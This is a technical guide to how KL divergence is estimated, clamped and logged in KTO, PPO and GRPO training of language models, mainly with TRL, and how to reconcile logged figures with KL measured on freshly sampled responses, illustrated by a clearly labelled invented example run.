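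This calculation assumes that u and s stay constant over the stretch, which is doubtful early in training. It also fails when every entry is zero. A run of 100 zeros suggests that the mean is at least about 1.9 standard deviations below zero, but does not show how far that is in nats.

With a saved checkpoint and the reference model, there is a way to recover the raw average without editing the trainer. Run its evaluation twice on the same batches, once normally and once with the two models swapped. Swapping them reverses the sign of every raw average v, and

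max(0, v) − max(0, −v) = v

so subtracting the second `eval_kl` from the first gives the unclamped average over all the batches. If either figure is negative, the installed version doesn't clamp, and the first figure is already the one we want. Either way, the result is still an average over mismatched text and so doesn't estimate the drift.

### Why clamping makes sense in the loss

Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the clamp because it lowers variance. With a mean of zero and s = 2 nats, clamping reduces the standard deviation from 2 to 1.17. The reference point is also an estimate of a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so replacing any single negative estimate with zero always brings it closer to the true value.

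The floor also changes how training treats undesirable responses. Suppose the raw average is −10 nats and an undesirable response already has a log-ratio of −20. With β = 0.1 and the reference point at −10, the response's gradient multiplier is 79 percent of the maximum. Clamping the reference point to zero lowers this to 42 percent, so training does less to suppress a response that is already much less likely than under the reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues mention that a non-negative KL term causes this faster saturation.

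They also argue that bias is tolerable because people's own reference points would be biased too, giving too much weight to outputs they had recently judged. That is a reasonable defence of the reference point as a model of human judgement, but it is irrelevant to how far the policy has moved.

The lower variance of clamped values matters less once we average over many batches. The loss uses each estimate once, so accepting a small bias to reduce noise is reasonable there. Averaging reduces the noise but not the bias. If the true value is zero, the mean of clamped values is more accurate for up to four batches, and the mean of raw values is more accurate for five or more. With s = 2, the root-mean-square error over the ten steps in a default logging interval is 0.63 nats for the raw mean and 0.88 for the clamped mean. Over 100 steps, the errors are 0.20 and 0.81.

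### What to log instead

The loss can keep its clamp as long as the program also records the number before clamping. In outline:

```
d = policy_KL_logps - reference_KL_logps    # one log-ratio per pair
d = gather(d.detach())                      # pairs from all devices
raw = d.mean()
z0 = raw.clamp(min=0)                       # for the loss only

metrics["kl_raw"]     = raw
metrics["kl_square"]  = (d ** 2).mean()
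metrics["kl_clamped"] = 1 if raw < 0 else 0
```

In the August 2025 code, the logging function averages every metric in the store, so new entries reach the log once the loss function passes them on. The extra computation is negligible because the program already has the log-ratios.

Over a logging interval, the variance of the log-ratios is the average of `kl_square` minus the square of the average `kl_raw`. Dividing the variance by the number of pairs in the interval and taking the square root gives the standard error. Logging the mean square is better than logging a standard deviation for each batch, because standard deviations don't average correctly and leave out the variation between batches.

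The third entry gives the share of batches clamped. If that share is 95 percent, the run has been almost identical to the KTO ablation without a reference point. Before the first update, the raw average is zero and the flag is 0, so a reader of the log can tell a true zero from a clamped one. When the loss has no KL term, the program should omit these entries instead of writing zeros.

In the three-response example, suppose the policy is halfway through its movement and the interval covers ten batches of eight pairs. The clamped column would show about 0.0001 nats. The new columns would show a raw average of −0.15, with a standard error of 0.02, and about 99 percent of batches clamped. The raw average differs from the true KL of 0.021 nats, but it clearly shows that the policy has moved.

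### Sampled-text estimates

A sampled-text estimate shouldn't be clamped either, even though the true KL is never negative. The code sketch in Lambert's lecture correctly keeps the sign when it subtracts the two log-probabilities, because negative values have to cancel positive ones in the average. In the three-response example, clamping each response's value before averaging gives 0.236 nats, nearly three times the true 0.085.

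Clamping batch averages causes less error, but the error is still large when drift is small. The next table shows the long-run mean for batches of eight policy responses, using the earlier approximation that the variance of a log-ratio is twice the KL.

| True KL | Mean after clamping each batch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.039 | 2.0 |
| 0.002 | 0.010 | 5.0 |

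At the bottom of the table, the clamped mean depends mostly on noise, which shrinks with the square root of the KL. A tenfold difference in drift, between 0.02 and 0.002 nats, therefore looks fourfold.

Clamping also hides the clearly negative estimates that would point to a fault. The script reports zero instead, and a reader could easily conclude that the model has barely changed. It is better to report a small negative estimate as it stands, with its standard error. If a chart or formula needs a nonnegative value, the exact next-token and per-token control-variate estimators provide one without clamping.

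## How PPO and GRPO training logs compute KL

PPO and GRPO train on rollouts, so the KL in their logs comes from text that the policy recently generated. This avoids the main error in KTO's KL figure, and at best the logged value estimates KL on the training prompts from sampled text. But libraries use different formulas and units, and the policy being scored may have changed since it generated the rollouts.

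### What the columns contain

TRL's PPO and GRPO trainers log three KL figures between them.

| Trainer and column | Compares the policy with | Estimator | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, `objective/kl` | Reference model | Log-ratio by default | Nats per response |
| PPO, `policy/approxkl_avg` | Policy before the update | Squared | Nats per token |
| GRPO, `kl` | Reference model | Control-variate | Nats per token |

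The PPO trainer uses its KL estimate to penalize the reward. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* defines the penalty as a coefficient, 0.05 by default, times the per-token KL summed over the response. An older Hugging Face guide to the log defines it as the coefficient times `objective/kl`, so `objective/kl` must be a total per response. You can check this in any PPO log by dividing the absolute value of `objective/non_score_reward` by the coefficient and comparing the result with `objective/kl`. With the default coefficient, a penalty of 0.3 corresponds to 6 nats.

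Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, in a copy from April 2026, applies the control-variate formula to each token of each rollout. A drift of 6 nats over 300-token responses would appear as 6 in a PPO log, summed over the response, and as 0.02 in a GRPO log, averaged per token. The code that averages the token values in the installed version is worth checking before converting between the two, because pooling all tokens can give a different result from averaging within each response first.

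Many GRPO logs have no `kl` column. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the program logs KL only if the penalty coefficient is nonzero, and the default is zero. A missing column therefore doesn't indicate whether the model has drifted. Setting the coefficient to about 10⁻⁶ should restore the column with almost no effect on training, but it requires running the reference model on every batch.

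The logged KL also depends on which model the code uses as the reference. Many runs train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. For a new adapter, the GRPO code uses the model without the adapter as the reference. If the run continues training an existing adapter, the reference is the model with a copy of that adapter from the start of the run, so the logged KL restarts from zero and leaves out the earlier drift.

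Other libraries usually name the formula in the configuration file. *A Comedy of Estimators* lists the settings that put the log-ratio in the reward: `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` in VeRL, `kl_estimator="k1"` in OpenRLHF and `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` in SkyRL.

Even when everything matches, each logged step uses a small sample. With 64 rollouts and a true KL of 0.02 nats, the log-ratio estimator has a relative error of about 125 percent, so `objective/kl` can easily be negative in the first steps of a healthy run.

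### Drift from the reference and change since the last rollouts

A PPO or GRPO update uses three versions of the model. The GRPO pseudocode in Swift, another training library, computes separate log-probabilities for the current policy, the old policy that generated the rollouts, and the reference model. Only the comparison between the current policy and the reference model measures drift. Comparing the current policy with the old one shows whether an update is too large.

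TRL's `policy/approxkl_avg` compares the current policy with the old one and, according to the manual, is not the same as `objective/kl`. Twinkle's GRPO metric, `train/approx_kl`, has a less clear name, but the function that computes it takes the old policy's log-probabilities and has no argument for the reference model's. A reader who mistook this metric for drift from the reference model would conclude that the policy had hardly moved.

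We can't add up these small steps to get the drift either. Suppose the KL between the policies before and after each round of updates is 0.0001 nats per token. KL grows with the square of the distance the policy moves, so 100 rounds in the same direction give a drift of about 1 nat per token, while 100 rounds in unrelated directions give about 0.01. The `approxkl_avg` curve would be flat at 0.0001 in both cases.

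### Rollouts from an earlier policy

Generating text is slow, so programs often reuse it. TRL's PPO trainer makes four passes over each set of rollouts by default. The KL penalty is part of the reward, which the program computes before the first pass, so `objective/kl` still comes from fresh text. In GRPO, the KL term is part of the loss, so the program recomputes it at every update with the latest weights. If the program makes several updates per set of rollouts, those after the first use text from an earlier policy. TRL's GRPO trainer makes one pass by default. Asynchronous systems generate and train at the same time, so their rollouts can come from a much older policy. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports experiments with asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20.

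To see what the lag does, suppose training moves the policy steadily in one direction, and the rollouts come from a policy that had covered a fraction f of the present distance from the reference model. As shown for KTO, the average log-ratio on text from a distribution m is KL(m‖ρ) − KL(m‖π). For small movements, the first term is about f² times the true KL and the second is (1 − f)² times it, so

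average log-ratio ≈ (2f − 1) · KL

Stale rollouts distort the start of a KL curve far more than the rest. With a lag of ten updates, the log-ratio estimate is about zero at update 20, where f is 0.5, but only 10 percent too low at update 200, where f is 0.95.

The control-variate estimator reacts differently. The next table applies both formulas to the three-response example, where the true KL is 0.085 nats. The last row uses the foreign text from the KTO discussion, which contains A, B and C in proportions 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

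| Source of the text | Log-ratio | Control-variate |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Policy halfway through its movement | −0.003 | 0.100 |
| Reference model | −0.092 | 0.115 |
| Foreign text | −0.372 | 0.171 |

On text that is only somewhat stale, the control-variate form is much closer to the true KL. On the foreign text, its values for A, B and C are 0.051, 0.095 and 0.307, and their average is 0.2 × 0.051 + 0.4 × 0.095 + 0.4 × 0.307 = 0.171. This is twice the true KL but still looks plausible. The log-ratio estimate is further off, but it is negative, which shows that something is wrong because KL cannot be negative.

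On the foreign text, the inverse probability ratio w averages 1.54 instead of 1. The control-variate estimate therefore differs from the plain log-ratio by 0.54, which is visible if both are logged.

Very large values of w are another clue. A single token with a log-ratio of −10 has a control-variate value of about 22,000, which adds 2.2 nats to an average over 10,000 tokens. On the policy's own text, w averages 1, so at most one token in 22,000 can have a w that large. If such tokens cause isolated spikes in the `kl` column more often than that, the text is not a fair sample from the policy.

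Stale rollouts often give a log-ratio curve a sawtooth shape, because the value falls while the program reuses a set of rollouts and jumps back when new ones arrive. In TRL's PPO log, staleness also causes `val/ratio_var`, the variance of the probability ratio between the current and old policies, to rise above zero.

### Correcting with importance weights

If we know the probability m(y) with which the earlier policy generated each response, we can remove the bias by multiplying the response's value by π(y)/m(y). The average over m of (π/m) × value is the same sum as the average over π of the value. For the foreign text, the weights are 3.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C, and the control-variate average becomes

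0.2 × 3.5 × 0.051 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.095 + 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.307 = 0.085

The log-ratio average also becomes 0.085, but its standard deviation rises from 0.39 on the policy's own text to 0.55, so it needs almost twice as many responses for the same precision. In this example, the standard deviation of the control-variate form falls from 0.076 to 0.048 because the foreign text happens to contain many copies of C, which has the largest value.

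Weighting usually works less well for long responses. A response's weight is the product of its token weights, and the logarithm of that product is often roughly normal. When it is, N weighted responses are about as informative as N/exp(2K) fresh ones, where K is the KL per response between the policy that generated the text and the current one. At K = 0.1 nats, the effective sample size falls by 18 percent. At 1 nat, it takes about seven stale responses to match one fresh one, and at 3 nats about 400. *A Comedy of Estimators* notes that the variance of whole-response weights is a problem for long sequences, and that practical systems use token weights or none.

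Token weighting multiplies each token's KL value only by that token's ratio. This gives the correct expected KL at each position, given the text before it, but that text still comes from the old policy. TRL offers this weighting for GRPO as `use_bias_correction_kl`.

The option has less effect if the user has also set `importance_sampling_level` to "sequence", because the code then averages the log-ratios between the current and old policies over the tokens before taking the exponential. For a 300-token response that has become 3 nats more likely since it was generated, the true weight is about 20, but this setting gives 1.01.

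### When two programs disagree about the same policy

Rollouts often come from a fast generation engine such as vLLM, whose probabilities differ slightly from the training program's. TRL's GRPO trainer keeps this difference out of the log-ratio by using the training program to score the text under both models. But the text is still sampled from the engine's distribution, which causes the same kind of error as sampling from an old policy.

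TRL corrects for the mismatch by default when it generates with vLLM, but it doesn't apply the correction to the KL. In the April 2026 code, TRL multiplies the reward part of the loss by the importance ratio and then adds the KL term.

You can usually tell from the log whether this matters. TRL records the mean and maximum absolute difference between the two programs' log-probabilities under `sampling/sampling_logp_difference`. It also records the minimum, mean and maximum importance ratio. The mean ratio should be close to 1, or slightly lower because TRL caps or discards large ratios before recording the mean. Swift's *training inference mismatch* describes a more convenient column, `rollout_correction/kl`, which estimates the KL from the engine's policy to the training program's.

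If a log also contains the plain log-ratio to the reference model, on the same tokens and in the same unit, we can add the two:

average log(π/ρ) + average log(m/π) = average log(m/ρ)

where m is the engine's policy. The right-hand side is the drift of the model that actually wrote the text. Before the first update, when the policy and reference weights are identical, the first term is zero and the sum is pure numerical mismatch. That value is the floor below which the log can't show real drift. The addition doesn't work with the control-variate column.

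### How a penalty turns into a bonus

When the average log-ratio is negative, PPO's KL penalty increases the reward. If tokens are sampled from the policy's full distribution, a negative average is only noise, but truncated sampling can keep the average negative throughout the run. In the earlier example, top-2 sampling from a flattened policy gave an average of −0.058 nats.

If that were the average at every token, a coefficient of 0.05 would add 0.0029 to the reward per token, or 0.87 on top of the score for a 300-token response. The policy could then raise its reward just by writing longer responses. For comparison, the two sample summaries in Hugging Face's PPO manual have scores of 3.9 and 6.8.

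Enforcing a minimum length has a similar effect. In the earlier example, a minimum of 20 tokens lowered the estimate by 1.9 nats. If the policy's stopping probability at those positions rose from 0.10 to 0.50, the total would fall to −13.7 nats and the bonus at each position would grow from 0.10 to 0.68, even though the text would not change. The penalty does not limit how much probability the policy gives to tokens that the sampler can never pick.

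In TRL's PPO log, the sign of a truncation error is `objective/rlhf_reward` staying above `objective/scores`. `objective/rlhf_reward` is the score after the penalty, so it should be lower than `objective/scores` once the policy has moved. GRPO's control-variate column can't go negative, so a truncation error has to be found another way. If the engine returns probabilities renormalised over the tokens it kept, the mean importance ratio falls below 1, to 0.9 for top-2 sampling from the original policy in the three-response example. If it returns the untruncated probabilities, the ratio stays at 1 and the error can be found only by checking the generation settings.

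Sampling temperature also changes the logged figure, and TRL's PPO trainer samples at 0.7 by default. In the three-response example, scoring text sampled at 0.7 with the models' unaltered probabilities gives 0.184 nats. Dividing both models' logits by 0.7 before computing the log-ratio gives 0.136, which is the true KL between the two models as sampled at that temperature. An evaluation at temperature 1 would give 0.085, so a logged figure can be more than 50% higher than an evaluation's without an error in either.

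### Which tokens count

GRPO's code correctly keeps each response up to and including its first end token and leaves out text from tools, such as search results, which the policy didn't write.

The option `mask_truncated_completions` is more troublesome because it removes every response that reached the length limit, which biases the average just as it does for sampled text. In the stopping example above, with a limit of ten tokens, the pooled control-variate average is 0.021 nats per token over all responses and 0.043 with the truncated responses masked. When this option is on, the warning sign is a high `completions/clipped_ratio`, the share of truncated responses.

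Changes in response length also move a per-token curve even when total drift stays the same, as explained for sampled text. In a GRPO log, we can correct for this by multiplying `kl` by `completions/mean_length`, since both follow the same rule about tool output. A `kl` of 0.01 with a mean length of 600 is about 6 nats per response. The product is exact only if the program averages `kl` over all tokens pooled together. Averaging small batches separately gives too much weight to batches of short responses.

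### A correct value can have the wrong gradient

Even a correct logged KL value doesn't show whether the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

PPO subtracts the KL estimate from the reward and treats it as a fixed number, while GRPO adds it to the loss and differentiates it. Differentiating the estimate captures how the policy affects the KL through the formula, but not through which responses it generates.

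The plain log-ratio is the extreme case. The reference model is fixed, so only log π has a gradient, and its average over the policy's samples is

Σ π · ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇1 = 0

The gradient of a log-ratio in the loss therefore averages to zero, even though the log-ratio itself is an unbiased estimate of the KL. For the three-response example, we can calculate the average gradient with respect to each response's logit. Training moves each logit opposite to its gradient.

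| Response | True KL gradient | Log-ratio in loss | Control-variate in loss | Control-variate in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.176 | 0 | 0.200 | −0.024 |
| B | −0.098 | 0 | −0.100 | 0.002 |
| C | −0.078 | 0 | −0.100 | 0.022 |

Putting the log-ratio in the reward gives the true gradient of KL(π‖ρ). So does using the squared estimator in the loss, even though its estimate of the KL value is biased. GRPO uses the control-variate estimator in the loss, which gives the gradient of KL(ρ‖π) instead. The two gradients are similar here.

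The last column has the wrong sign. When subtracted from the reward, the control-variate form penalises C the most, by 0.307, because C's probability has changed the most. But training has already made C rarer than it was under the reference model, and the penalty makes it rarer still. TRL's PPO trainer uses this form as a reward penalty when `kl_estimator="k3"` is set, and its manual recommends the estimator for its lower variance. With that setting, a rise in `objective/kl` may be partly caused by the penalty.

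Experiments mostly agree with the algebra. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. Putting the log-ratio in the loss produced the most KL for a given reward, whatever the coefficient. The control-variate loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves of reward against KL, which the researchers attribute to the small drift. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the two started far apart. The correct gradient reduced the KL, while the control-variate loss barely reduced it. Gradients that also counted each token's effect on later positions, which token-by-token losses leave out, reduced the KL fastest.

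*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports GRPO runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with fresh rollouts and a KL penalty coefficient of 0.5. Training with the log-ratio in the loss was almost the same as training without a penalty. The squared loss kept the policy closer to the reference model than the control-variate loss did.

They also point out that the control-variate loss is too weak on responses that have become much more likely. Its gradient for a response is proportional to 1 − w, which can never exceed 1, while the correct gradient is proportional to the log-ratio. For a response with a log-ratio of 5 nats, the two factors are 0.99 and 5. A GRPO log can therefore record a large drift accurately while the penalty does little to limit it.

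*A Comedy of Estimators* compared the log-ratio and control-variate forms of the KL estimate, each applied in the reward and in the loss. Its main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on mathematics with KL coefficients from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and place | Training |
|---|---|
| Log-ratio in reward | Stable, best test scores |
| Control-variate in loss | Stable, lower scores |
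| Log-ratio in loss | Unstable at several coefficients |
| Control-variate in reward | Partial or complete collapse at every coefficient |

The instability in the third row is compatible with the uneventful runs of Liu and colleagues, because a gradient that averages zero still adds noise, and how much noise destabilizes a run depends on the model and settings. With asynchronous training, all four have biased gradients, but the same two stayed stable, even in setups that were unstable without a penalty.

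The KL coefficient alone is weak evidence that the penalty restrained the policy. Two runs with the same coefficient can have different KL curves because one put the KL estimate in the reward and the other put it in the loss. The direct test is to repeat the run with a negligible coefficient, such as 10⁻⁶, which still makes TRL log the `kl` column, and see whether the curve changes.

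## How to compare a training log with a sampled-text measurement

A training log and a measurement on fresh responses can give different KL values for the same model even when neither contains an error. Before comparing them, we need to know which settings they share. The table lists nine settings for a typical sampled-text measurement and for TRL's KTO trainer, based on the trainer's August 2025 code and August 2026 defaults.

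| Setting | KTO log | Sampled-text measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Policy before each update in the interval | One saved checkpoint |
| Reference model | Model at the start of this run | Whichever model the script loads |
| Prompts | Training prompts | Often held-out prompts |
| Source of the text | Dataset responses to other prompts | New responses from the policy |
| Unit | Nats per response | Nats per response or per token |
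| Estimator | Log-ratio | Log-ratio or exact next-token |
| Clamping | Each batch average | None |
| Averaging window | Ten steps | None |
| Numerical precision | 32-bit | Often 16-bit |

PPO and GRPO logs match the right-hand column more closely because their text comes from the policy, but their units and estimators vary between programs.

Differences in checkpoint and averaging window matter most at the start of a run. With ten-step logging, the value logged at step 10 averages over the policies after 0 to 9 updates, while a checkpoint saved at step 10 has had all ten updates. If the policy moves steadily in one direction, KL grows with the square of the number of updates. The logged value would then be only 29 percent of the checkpoint's KL, even if every value in the average were exact. By step 200 it would be 95 percent.

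The reference model can change between runs without anyone choosing a new one. Unless the user supplies a reference, Hugging Face's KTO trainer uses the model as it was at the start of the current run. If someone starts a second run from a KTO-trained model, the logged KL therefore starts again from zero.

Papers also describe KTO's KL differently. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the reference point as an average over preferred responses, each with its own prompt, using the mean log-probability per token. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead use mismatched pairs of prompts and responses, and sum over the tokens.

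Some papers report KL in bits per byte, such as *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025), which compares checkpoints from pretraining. Multiplying by 0.693 and by the number of bytes in a response converts this to nats per response. A KL of 0.001 bits per byte is about 0.8 nats over a 1,200-byte response.

The KTO trainer normally runs in 32-bit precision, but a measuring script that loads the model with `from_pretrained`, the usual loading function, may run in BF16. Since version 5 of the Transformers library, that function has taken its default precision from the model's configuration.

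### Changing one setting at a time

The reconciliation starts with one saved checkpoint and computes four figures:

- (a) the logged figure, recomputed with the checkpoint's weights
- (b) the same batches without clamping
- (c) fresh policy responses to the same prompts
- (d) fresh policy responses to held-out prompts

All four should use the plain log-ratio and the same reference model, precision and unit. If the final measurement uses the exact next-token estimator, it is best to switch to that estimator only after step (d), on the same text.

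**Step (a)** requires recomputing the recorded figure because the weights changed during the logging interval. This is fairly easy with KTO, since the trainer reads its dataset in order. With one device, eight examples per step and no gradient accumulation, steps 191 to 200 of the first pass use examples 1,521 to 1,600. The batch size has to match the original run because the pairing and the clamp depend on it. If the recomputed figure differs from the recorded one, the likely causes are the changing weights, dropout, or a reference model that changed during the run.

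The change from (a) to (b) shows the effect of clamping alone. Both figures use the same log-ratios, so their difference for those batches has no sampling error. The unclamped average can still be noisy. If batch averages have a standard deviation of 1 nat, ten batches give a standard error of 0.32 nats and 400 batches give 0.05. Running both steps over several hundred batches is therefore worthwhile, and it is possible because the weights no longer change.

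Only the source of the text should change between (b) and (c), so each prompt should appear as often as it did in the batches. If the dataset came from preference pairs, most prompts appear twice, and each of those needs two fresh responses.

Any policy responses the trainer has already saved aren't suitable for this step. In Hugging Face's August 2025 code, the option `generate_during_eval` samples from both models and writes the text to a table. It uses only the prompts of undesirable examples in one random batch, and it removes special tokens, including the end token, when decoding.

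Only the prompts change between (c) and (d). A lower KL on the held-out prompts suggests that part of the drift is specific to the training prompts, provided the two sets cover similar subjects. The trainer's `eval_kl` can't replace (d) because, even if it comes from held-out prompts, it still uses the dataset's responses and the clamp.

*Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) similarly checks whether its result depends on the choice of text. The researchers had used one corpus both to choose their training mixture and to measure an approximate KL from a target model. They repeated the measurement on a new sample of 10,000 texts from the same source, the Pile, and on a corpus from a different source. Their method still gave a lower KL than the baseline in every setting.

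For PPO and GRPO, the comparison requires rollouts saved during training, because the policy will produce different text if it samples again. Step (b) uses these rollouts, and any difference from (c) suggests stale rollouts or restricted sampling.

### Two checks on the measurement

The untrained policy must give a KL of zero. The earlier test of the scoring code loaded the reference model as both policy and reference. Here the policy should be the checkpoint that the trainer saved before its first update, so that the test also checks whether the weights were saved and loaded correctly and whether the right reference was used. Every log-ratio should again be zero, apart from rounding. Checking only the average could miss errors of opposite sign that cancel.

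The check fails, as it should, if the script measures drift from a different model, such as the original base model instead of the supervised model that training started from. Subtracting the initial value from later ones doesn't solve this. Write ρ for the supervised model and b for the base model. Then

KL(π‖b) = KL(π‖ρ) + average of log(ρ/b) over the policy's responses

The last term changes as the policy changes, so its value at step 0 is not the right correction at step 200.

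The other check is to repeat the measurement with new random seeds. The two results should differ by less than twice √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are their standard errors. About one repeat in 20 will differ by more than this even when nothing is wrong.

Repeating the measurement with the same prompts shows only how much the estimate varies with the sampled text. In the film-review experiment of Amini and colleagues, which kept the prompts the same, the standard deviation was 0.16 nats, so two repetitions should usually agree within about 0.45 nats. A standard error calculated from the spread between prompts also includes variation from the choice of prompts, so testing it requires a new set. If two runs agree to the last digit, the new seed probably had no effect, perhaps because the program was using greedy decoding.

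Changing the training seed is different from changing the sampling seed, because each training run produces a new policy. Amini and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning five times with each of two estimators for the KL gradient. The runs with the log-ratio estimator ended with quite different KL values. Those differences are mostly between the policies themselves, so generating more responses from one policy wouldn't reduce them.

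### An invented KTO run

The numbers in this example are invented and are in nats per response. The raw average is the mean over mismatched pairs before clamping. The sampled-text figures come from fresh responses to the training prompts.

| Step | Raw average | Logged `kl` | Sampled-text KL | Sampled ÷ logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 50 | −0.6 | 0.17 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 200 | −0.2 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
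| 1,000 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

After step 0, the batch averages have a standard deviation of 1 nat, and the logged column gives long-run values from the earlier formula for a clamped mean. A single logged point averages only ten batches, so it would scatter around these values by about 0.12 nats at step 50 and 0.16 at step 200. That scatter could easily hide the rise from 0.17 to 0.31.

The sampled-text figures show that the policy had reached a quarter of its final KL by step 200 and that its drift was slowing. Someone who had only the log would conclude that the policy barely moved for 200 steps and then began to drift faster. The logged figure at step 200 is only 10 percent of its final value, and it grows almost four times as fast per step afterwards as it did between steps 50 and 200.

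The raw average would show by step 50 that the policy had moved, because two identical models can't give a clearly nonzero average. But its size doesn't reliably show how far the policy has moved. Between steps 50 and 200, the KL almost quadruples while the raw average goes from −0.6 to −0.2, which looks like a return towards the reference model.

Doubling the logged figure gives the correct KL at step 1,000 and a fairly close one at step 50, but at step 200 it gives 0.62 instead of 1.5. The ratio of the policy's KL to the logged figure also depends on the batch size. With four times as many pairs per batch, the standard deviation would halve, and the logged figure would be 0.03 at step 50 and 0.12 at step 200. The policy's KL would be unchanged, so it would be about 13 times the logged figure at both of those steps and still twice the logged figure at step 1,000.

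No constant factor works for the raw average either, because the factor would have to be negative at steps 50 and 200 and positive at step 1,000. As shown for KTO, the raw average compares how far the mismatched text is from each model, which doesn't determine how far the models are from each other.

Here is the reconciliation for step 200, with an invented figure of 1.2 nats for held-out prompts.

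| Figure | Nats | Change | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Logged formula | 0.31 | – | – |
| (b) Without clamping | −0.20 | −0.51 | Clamping |
| (c) Fresh responses, same prompts | 1.50 | +1.70 | Source of the text |
| (d) Fresh responses, held-out prompts | 1.20 | −0.30 | Prompts |

Comparing only the first and last rows gives a gap of 0.89 nats. This is about half the error caused by the text, because clamping and the change of prompts offset the rest.

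The last change also needs a standard error. If a log-ratio's variance is about twice the KL, then with 512 prompts in each set and one response per prompt, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.10 nats, so the drop of 0.3 would be about three standard errors. Variation between prompts would weaken this evidence.

### Patterns of disagreement

The next table lists common disagreements and where to look first. Several causes can be present at once.

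| Pattern | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Log near zero, sampled KL clearly positive | Clamping, or a loss without a KL term | Unclamped average and loss type |
| Log positive and flat, sampled KL near zero | Clamped noise | Larger batches, or no clamp |
| Figures still differ after unclamping | Different text | Fresh responses to the same prompts |
| Ratio close to the mean response length | Per-token and per-response units | Code that averages over tokens |
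| Ratio close to 1.44 or 0.69 | Bits and nats | Base of the logarithm |
| Logged figure is β times the expected one | Older KTO formula | Where the code multiplies by β |
| Sampled KL clearly nonzero at step 0 | Wrong reference, template or precision | Untrained policy in both roles |
| Sampled KL negative by many standard errors | Restricted sampling or missing end tokens | Generation settings and mask |
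| Log drops suddenly, sampled KL doesn't | Reference model changed | `sync_ref_model` and restarts |
| Log too low only at the start | Averaging window or stale rollouts | Log every step, with fresh rollouts |

A ratio is good evidence of a unit error only if it holds at several checkpoints. In the invented run, the ratio is 2.0 at step 1,000 but 4.8 at step 200, which rules out a missing factor of two in the code.

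The two figures can also agree by accident. If the raw average has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 nats, and the true KL is 0.8 nats, the log will also settle at 0.8 because the upward error from clamping equals the downward error from the text. Changing the batch size would break the match, so it's worth computing the unclamped figure even when the log and the measurement agree.

### Published comparisons

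No published run seems to report both KTO's logged KL and a KL measured on fresh responses from the same checkpoints, so we don't know how large the gap between the two usually is. The derivations show that it can be large and go in either direction, but its size depends on the dataset and the model.

The closest comparisons each vary something other than whether the text came from the policy. Amini and colleagues tracked KL during reinforcement learning with the exact next-token estimator and report the same overall trend with the plain log-ratio. Both estimators are unbiased on text from the policy, so this result is reassuring about the choice of estimator, but it doesn't show what would happen with text from another source.

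Tang and colleagues report both the KL on fresh responses and the average log-ratio on the dataset's preferred responses. That average fell below zero, which supports the argument that the source of the text matters. But each preferred response was paired with its own prompt, and the policies were trained with a loss other than KTO's, so the result doesn't give the size of the error in a KTO log.

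The missing experiment would take little compute. A Hugging Face example trains a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with KTO in about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors. Someone could save ten checkpoints, log the raw average and generate responses from each checkpoint. Repeating the run with a different batch size would also show how much of the gap comes from clamping. Results from one small model and one dataset wouldn't establish a general correction.

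### Which figure to use for which claim

Sampled text is the better basis for comparing methods at equal drift, provided the prompts, reference model and generation settings are the same for every method. Training logs are a poor basis because each method computes its logged KL on different text. Tang and colleagues measured all their policies in the same way, so a difference between online and offline training at a given KL can't come from two different KL formulas.

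Amini and colleagues similarly compared two estimators for the KL gradient. They trained 18 models with each, using KL coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1, and plotted reward against KL. Models trained with the exact next-token gradient made up 76 percent of the Pareto front, the set of models for which no other model had both a higher reward and a lower KL. Among models with a KL below 5 nats, the share was 95 percent. A measurement error that affected one group more than the other could have changed both percentages.

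Some training programs try to equalise drift automatically. As Lambert describes, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* set a target KL and let a controller adjust the penalty coefficient:

new coefficient = old coefficient × (1 + 0.1 × e)

where e is the relative difference between the measured KL and the target, limited to ±0.2. The coefficient can therefore change by at most 2 percent per update. Runs with different seeds end up near the same KL, which makes them easier to compare. But the controller can only equalise the KL estimate it receives. If one program's estimate is half the true KL and another's is correct, the same target allows twice as much drift in the first program.

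To choose a checkpoint, we should measure KL on sampled text at several saved checkpoints and evaluate the quality of their responses. We can use the log to help decide which checkpoints to measure, but a fixed limit on the logged value can be badly wrong. Suppose we want to stop the invented run at 1 nat. Interpolating linearly between the four steps, we find that the sampled-text KL reaches 1 nat at about step 130 and the logged figure at about step 405. If we stopped at step 405, the sampled-text KL would be about 2.7 nats.

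For monitoring a run, the log is usually the better choice because it takes almost no extra compute and updates every few steps. A consistent bias matters less here, since the aim is to notice sudden changes. In a GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B without a KL penalty, Lambert shows the reward climbing over about a million episodes while the logged KL rose and then fluctuated. He considers this healthy, so a steady rise or some fluctuation isn't a reason to stop a run. A jump far outside the curve's usual range is a reason to inspect the responses and take a sampled-text measurement. With KTO, the raw average and the rewards are also important to watch.

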